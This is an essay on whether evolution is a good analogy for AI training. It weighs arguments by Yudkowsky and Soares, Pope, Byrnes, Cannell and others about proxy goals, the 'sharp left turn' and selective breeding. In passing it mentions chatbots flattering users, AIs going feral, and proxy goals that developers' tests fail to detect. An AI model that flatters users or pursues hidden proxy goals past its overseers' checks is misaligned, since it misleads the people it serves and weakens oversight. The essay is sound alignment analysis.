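Developers train nearly all modern AI systems by gradient descent. The algorithm measures a system's error on a batch of examples and works out how the error would change if each of the system's internal numbers, or weights, were slightly different. It then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a weight w and an error L, the rule is

new w = w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

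where η sets the size of the step. If a system that ranks campsites relies too heavily on greenness, a batch of green sites without water will start to correct it.

Natural selection changes how common genes are, and genes influence how brains grow and what animals find pleasant. It cannot adjust a brain's connections one by one. Animal breeders estimate the change in one generation as R = h²S, where R is how far the offspring's average moves, h² is the heritability of the trait, and S is how far the parents' average differs from the whole population's. If people's liking for greenness averages 5 on a ten-point scale, the people who have children average 6, and h² is 0.3, the children will average 5.3. If h² is zero, the children will average 5 however strong the selection is, which may be why ten generations of severe selection did not shift the spider mites' preference for cucumber. Gradient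 descent can change a network without a suitable variant arising first.

The genome is also small. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The AI model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over 1,000 times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares think the shortage of space pushed selection towards simple solutions, such as producing creatures that looked friendly by making them real friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of special cases, so they expect it would find other solutions even in a copy of the ancestral environment.

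Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, thinks developers benefit from being able to give more detailed guidance than natural selection did. Selection favored only the spread of genes, so the drives it produced depended on many accidents of the ancestral environment. Developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves far fewer ways for a model to succeed for the wrong reasons.

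The CoinRun results suggest that she is only partly right. A genome may produce a proxy goal because the real objective is too complicated to encode. The CoinRun agents could have learned about the coin, as agents trained on more varied levels did, but the original levels did not require it. Finer adjustment addresses the difficulty of encoding the objective, but it doesn't help when the training environment doesn't require agents to learn that objective.

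Two other processes, selective breeding and learning within a lifetime, have their own supporters as better comparisons:

| | Natural selection | Selective breeding | Learning in a human life | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genes | Genes | Connections in a brain | Weights in a network |
| Who chooses the conditions | Nobody | The breeder | Parents and society, in part | The developer |
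| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | What the breeder wants | What feels rewarding | The developer's score |
| Time between adjustments | A generation | A generation | Probably under a second | One batch of examples |
| Can anyone start again? | No | Yes, from existing animals | No | Yes |

### Learning within a lifetime

Soares has warned of a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human history is the usual precedent cited for this. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the sudden rise in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Nearly all of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass on a useful amount of their learning through culture.

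Pope gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. English parkland, for example, spread from Stowe to Dubai in about a dozen generations, which is far too quick for genetic change but possible when gardeners can learn from books. AI developers do not discard billions of steps of learning after each small adjustment, so Pope sees no comparable store of wasted learning that an AI could suddenly start using.

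Pope's other objection matters more for landscapes. Each modern person is a new learner trained by their own life, rather than an ancestral human who finished training in Africa and then moved somewhere new. In Pope's terms, one system trained in environment A, and then a fresh copy of it trained in environment B. It would not be surprising if the two copies learned different goals.

In Pope's example, someone eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and becomes more likely to eat it again, which is how rewards normally work. The same goes for a homeowner who enjoys sitting beside an ornamental pond. On this view, an inherited liking for water is part of the reward, not a goal the homeowner learned. The fault, if there was one, was that the reward responded to the look of water when people needed something to drink. A developer would fix such a fault by changing the reward, whereas fixing the one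 in CoinRun required more varied levels.

One critic replied that evolution and learning within a lifetime can both count as training. On this view, a language model's initial training is like evolution, and the conversation it later reads is like a lifetime. The same critic agreed that eating ice cream is not a failure of generalization, but pointed out that developers can also reward the wrong thing because it is easier to measure. That seems right. An AI that drains a reservoir to fill ornamental lakes does the same harm to people downstream whether the fault lay in its reward or in how it generalized.

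Pope and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, have argued that people should study how humans come to value things before they theorize about imaginary AIs. For example, nobody knows how to build a mind that cares about diamonds from scratch, but some people do care about diamonds, so some process in their brains and lives must have produced that. Some process must likewise have led a person who loves a particular lake to love it. Turner and Pope don't think it matters much that evolution failed to produce creatures devoted to fitness, because nobody is going to build AI by rerunning evolution.

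Readers objected that no one has a step-by-step explanation of how human values form, and that some of the causes may not apply to AI. For example, people are fairly equal in power, which gives them a reason to treat one another well. Pope answered that no bird can lift a ton, yet the principles of bird flight carried over to aircraft that can. His analogy is a good reason to look for the principles behind human values, but no one can rely on them until someone finds them.

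The evidence is mixed on whether landscape taste comes mostly from upbringing. If it does, it is a poor example of what selection does, but a better example of how a learner generalizes from what it learned early on. The original environment would then be a person's childhood surroundings. Millions of people move from one kind of landscape to another, and researchers could count how often their tastes carry over, become distorted or fade.

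The results might not be reassuring. For example, someone who moves from Ohio to Phoenix and waters a lawn there out of homesickness has kept a taste learned where rain made it harmless. The comparison with AI training would also remain inexact, because parents do not choose what their children's brains find rewarding.

### Breeders and an absent designer

In selective breeding, unlike natural selection, a person chooses which traits to favour. Boudry and Friederich apply this distinction to AI in *The Selfish Machine?*, in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who has argued that competition will favour selfish AIs as natural selection favours selfish animals. They argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The most Darwinian processes make small changes, pass traits from a few parents to their offspring and involve no foresight. AI companies make large planned changes, copy ideas from one another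 and select systems for traits they want, possibly including docility. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication, though they agree that AIs which "went feral" and reproduced without supervision could be very dangerous.

Their paper is about selfishness, but its point about foresight also applies to proxy goals. A breeder who wanted people to love healthy places could have put them in a lush valley with poisoned water and bred from those who left. Natural selection could do the same only if such valleys were common enough to kill people.

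The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also prefers breeding as a comparison. He tentatively concludes that humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks that if careful people ran the breeding, it might fail only at abilities far beyond ours.

Selective breeding sometimes produces traits the breeder didn't expect. Doomimir, the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy*, mentions hens chosen for laying the most eggs in a shared coop, which turned out to be bullies that made their neighbours lay less. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of breeding less. Simplicia replies that a breeder who had thought carefully about the selection pressure could have expected this.

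A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares used tigers to argue that there is still reason to expect trouble. Tigers' prey struggle to tell orange from green, so selection for camouflage produced an animal that looks bright orange to humans. Developers may similarly produce traits that their tests can't detect. A critic objected that showing that many strange systems would pass the same tests isn't enough, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. That tendency is real, but the simple solution may not be the intended one, since "move right" is probably a simpler rule than "find the coin".

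Steven Byrnes, who has reviewed the arguments on both sides, agrees with Pope that selection is not the closest match for AI training. He compares the genome to the code developers write, and a human life to the training run. But he thinks a version of the pessimists' argument still holds under this comparison. To show this, he imagines a minor god called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago so that each will leave as many descendants as possible. She gives them a set of innate drives, tests them in Africa and goes away until 2025.

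Ev gave people a liking for novelty and beauty so that they would explore their surroundings. She returns to find some of them exploring video game landscapes without leaving the house. One reader defended her design, suspecting that players of a *Zelda* game might be more likely to go hiking afterwards. Nobody in the discussion had figures. Even if the reader is right, it is unclear whether Ev should be pleased, because, as Byrnes points out, she is fictional and could have had any of several aims that would have led her to the same design.

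Ev's return matters because people had made most of the changes themselves. A gardener can dig a lake and a programmer can draw one, while a bunting cannot build a wood with more edge. Byrnes expects an AI that keeps learning on its own to create new situations as people do, and thinks its developers might be as surprised as Ev was.

Byrnes also acknowledges two reasons for optimism. Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems and intervene. People can also have firm preferences about things they don't know how to do. Someone with no idea how to make a terrible plague can still be against making one, so an AI that had learned human preferences might apply them sensibly to abilities that no human has. He remains somewhat sceptical because he doubts that people will be able to follow every step of what such an AI learns.

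### Human numbers as a measure of success

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison between natural selection and AI training and claims that it supports optimism about alignment. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence tended to break the link between drives and reproduction, the human population should have shrunk as humans became more intelligent. Few people consciously pursue fitness, but he thinks this does not matter because their actual drives have still produced an enormous population.

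Several readers replied that selection does not favour large populations. It favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the whole species suffers. Suppose some people inherit a taste for camping right at a spring. They get the best of the water, but they foul it for everyone. If a share p of the population has the taste, let the average number of surviving children per person be

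without the taste: 1.2 × (1 − p/2)

with the taste: 1.1 × 1.2 × (1 − p/2)

People with the taste always leave 10% more children than their neighbours, so normal selection spreads it even after the population starts to shrink. The population grows by about 20% a generation while the taste is rare, but shrinks by a third each generation once everyone has it, because each person then leaves only 0.66 children on average.

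Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups, which limits genes of this kind, and that humans have not failed by any reasonable measure. The second point is some evidence against the idea that a clever species is bound to lose all connection with what selection favoured. But we can learn hardly anything about landscape preferences from the size of the population. Farming and medicine could have multiplied human numbers while people wasted a good deal of land and water on lawns. A population can be large even if many of its tastes are distorted, so long as none of them does much harm to survival or reproduction.

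### What the comparison can establish

Many defenders of the comparison need only one real case in which a process that rewarded results produced something that pursued a proxy for them. Such a case refutes the claim that rewarding an outcome must produce a desire for that outcome, even if selection and gradient descent differ in detail.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains why they expect AI training to do the same. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could plan for them, so selection gave them an urge to hoard nuts, which was much easier to produce than an understanding of winter, food and mating. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also picks up whatever most easily improves behaviour now, and suggest that chatbots flatter users because of a drive acquired this way. A liking for green valleys would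 fit the pattern, since our ancestors needed water long before anyone understood where it came from.

But language models may acquire understanding before drives, the reverse of the order in evolution. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, notes that they first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have some grasp of ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. This makes it more likely that training will build their motives out of those ideas. If early hominids had understood groundwater, selection might have attached the pleasure to groundwater instead of to green leaves. Carlsmith allows, though, that a system can understand an idea perfectly well without caring about it.

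Pope rejects using evolution even as an illustration. He imagines a car company whose cars sometimes explode because its managers use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from this, even though their own cars might catch fire for other reasons. The argument works well against treating the rise of human culture as a precedent for a sudden leap in AI abilities, but less well against using evolution to illustrate proxy goals. One cause of proxy goals is a cue that always accompanied the real objective, and this has already occurred in AI training.

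Evolved landscape preferences are no longer worth much as proof that optimization can produce a proxy goal, because experiments in CoinRun show directly that gradient descent can do so. The preferences would add something only if they helped to predict how common or severe such distortions will be in more capable AI systems. That prediction requires natural selection and AI training to match in whatever determines the size of the distortion.

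| Objection | Does selection still show that proxy goals can arise? | Effect on a forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent adjusts every weight | Yes | Fewer proxies from lack of space, but no fewer from ambiguous data |
| People learn throughout their lives | Yes, but only from tastes that are inherited | Childhood learning becomes the better guide |
| Developers can test and retrain | Yes | The distortion depends on what their tests miss |
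| Language models learn human ideas first | Yes | Crude drives are less likely, by an unknown amount |
| Human numbers have grown | Yes | Complete failure looks less certain |

Testing shows how much a forecast can depend on facts that evolution cannot supply. Suppose developers run ten independent tests, each with a 30% chance of exposing a given proxy goal. The chance that it escapes all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose that one proxy in five is of a kind that none of the tests can detect. The chance that a randomly chosen proxy escapes rises to

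0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Natural selection involved no such tests in advance, so the history of human taste gives no estimate of either the 30% or the one in five. Without these figures, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of seven or more.

### One species, judged by its own members

Doomimir returns to human evolution because it is the only known case in which one optimization process produced a general intelligence. This is a good reason to look at it, but a sample of one supports only vague predictions. Suppose someone wants to know how often selection gives intelligent species distorted tastes in habitat, and starts by treating every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one clear case of distortion, they should be 95% sure only that the frequency is above 22%.

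Billions of people still count as one case, because they share most of their evolutionary history. Mayflies and shrikes have separate histories, but they can't redesign their habitats, so they don't add comparable cases. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt that evolution would produce the same values if it started again from something like a jellyfish. A second intelligent species might prefer different landscapes, such as caves.

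The one case was also not chosen at random. A species whose tastes had led it to extinction would have no members left to study it, so people were certain to find that their own species had survived, whether such failures are rare or common. Cannell concedes this, but adds that we have found no ruined cities left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants. We could have existed even if there were such ruins, so their absence is some evidence that intelligent species do not usually die out from misdirected drives. The evidence is weak, because there would also be no ruins if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build a city.

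The same filter affects the landscape case. If an inherited taste had drawn everyone into waterless country, nobody would have survived to rate photographs, while a taste for ornamental ponds does little harm. Survivors will therefore tend to find that their own distortions are mild. They will probably find them recognizable too, because the people who judge whether liking golf courses is an understandable extension of an old taste share that taste.
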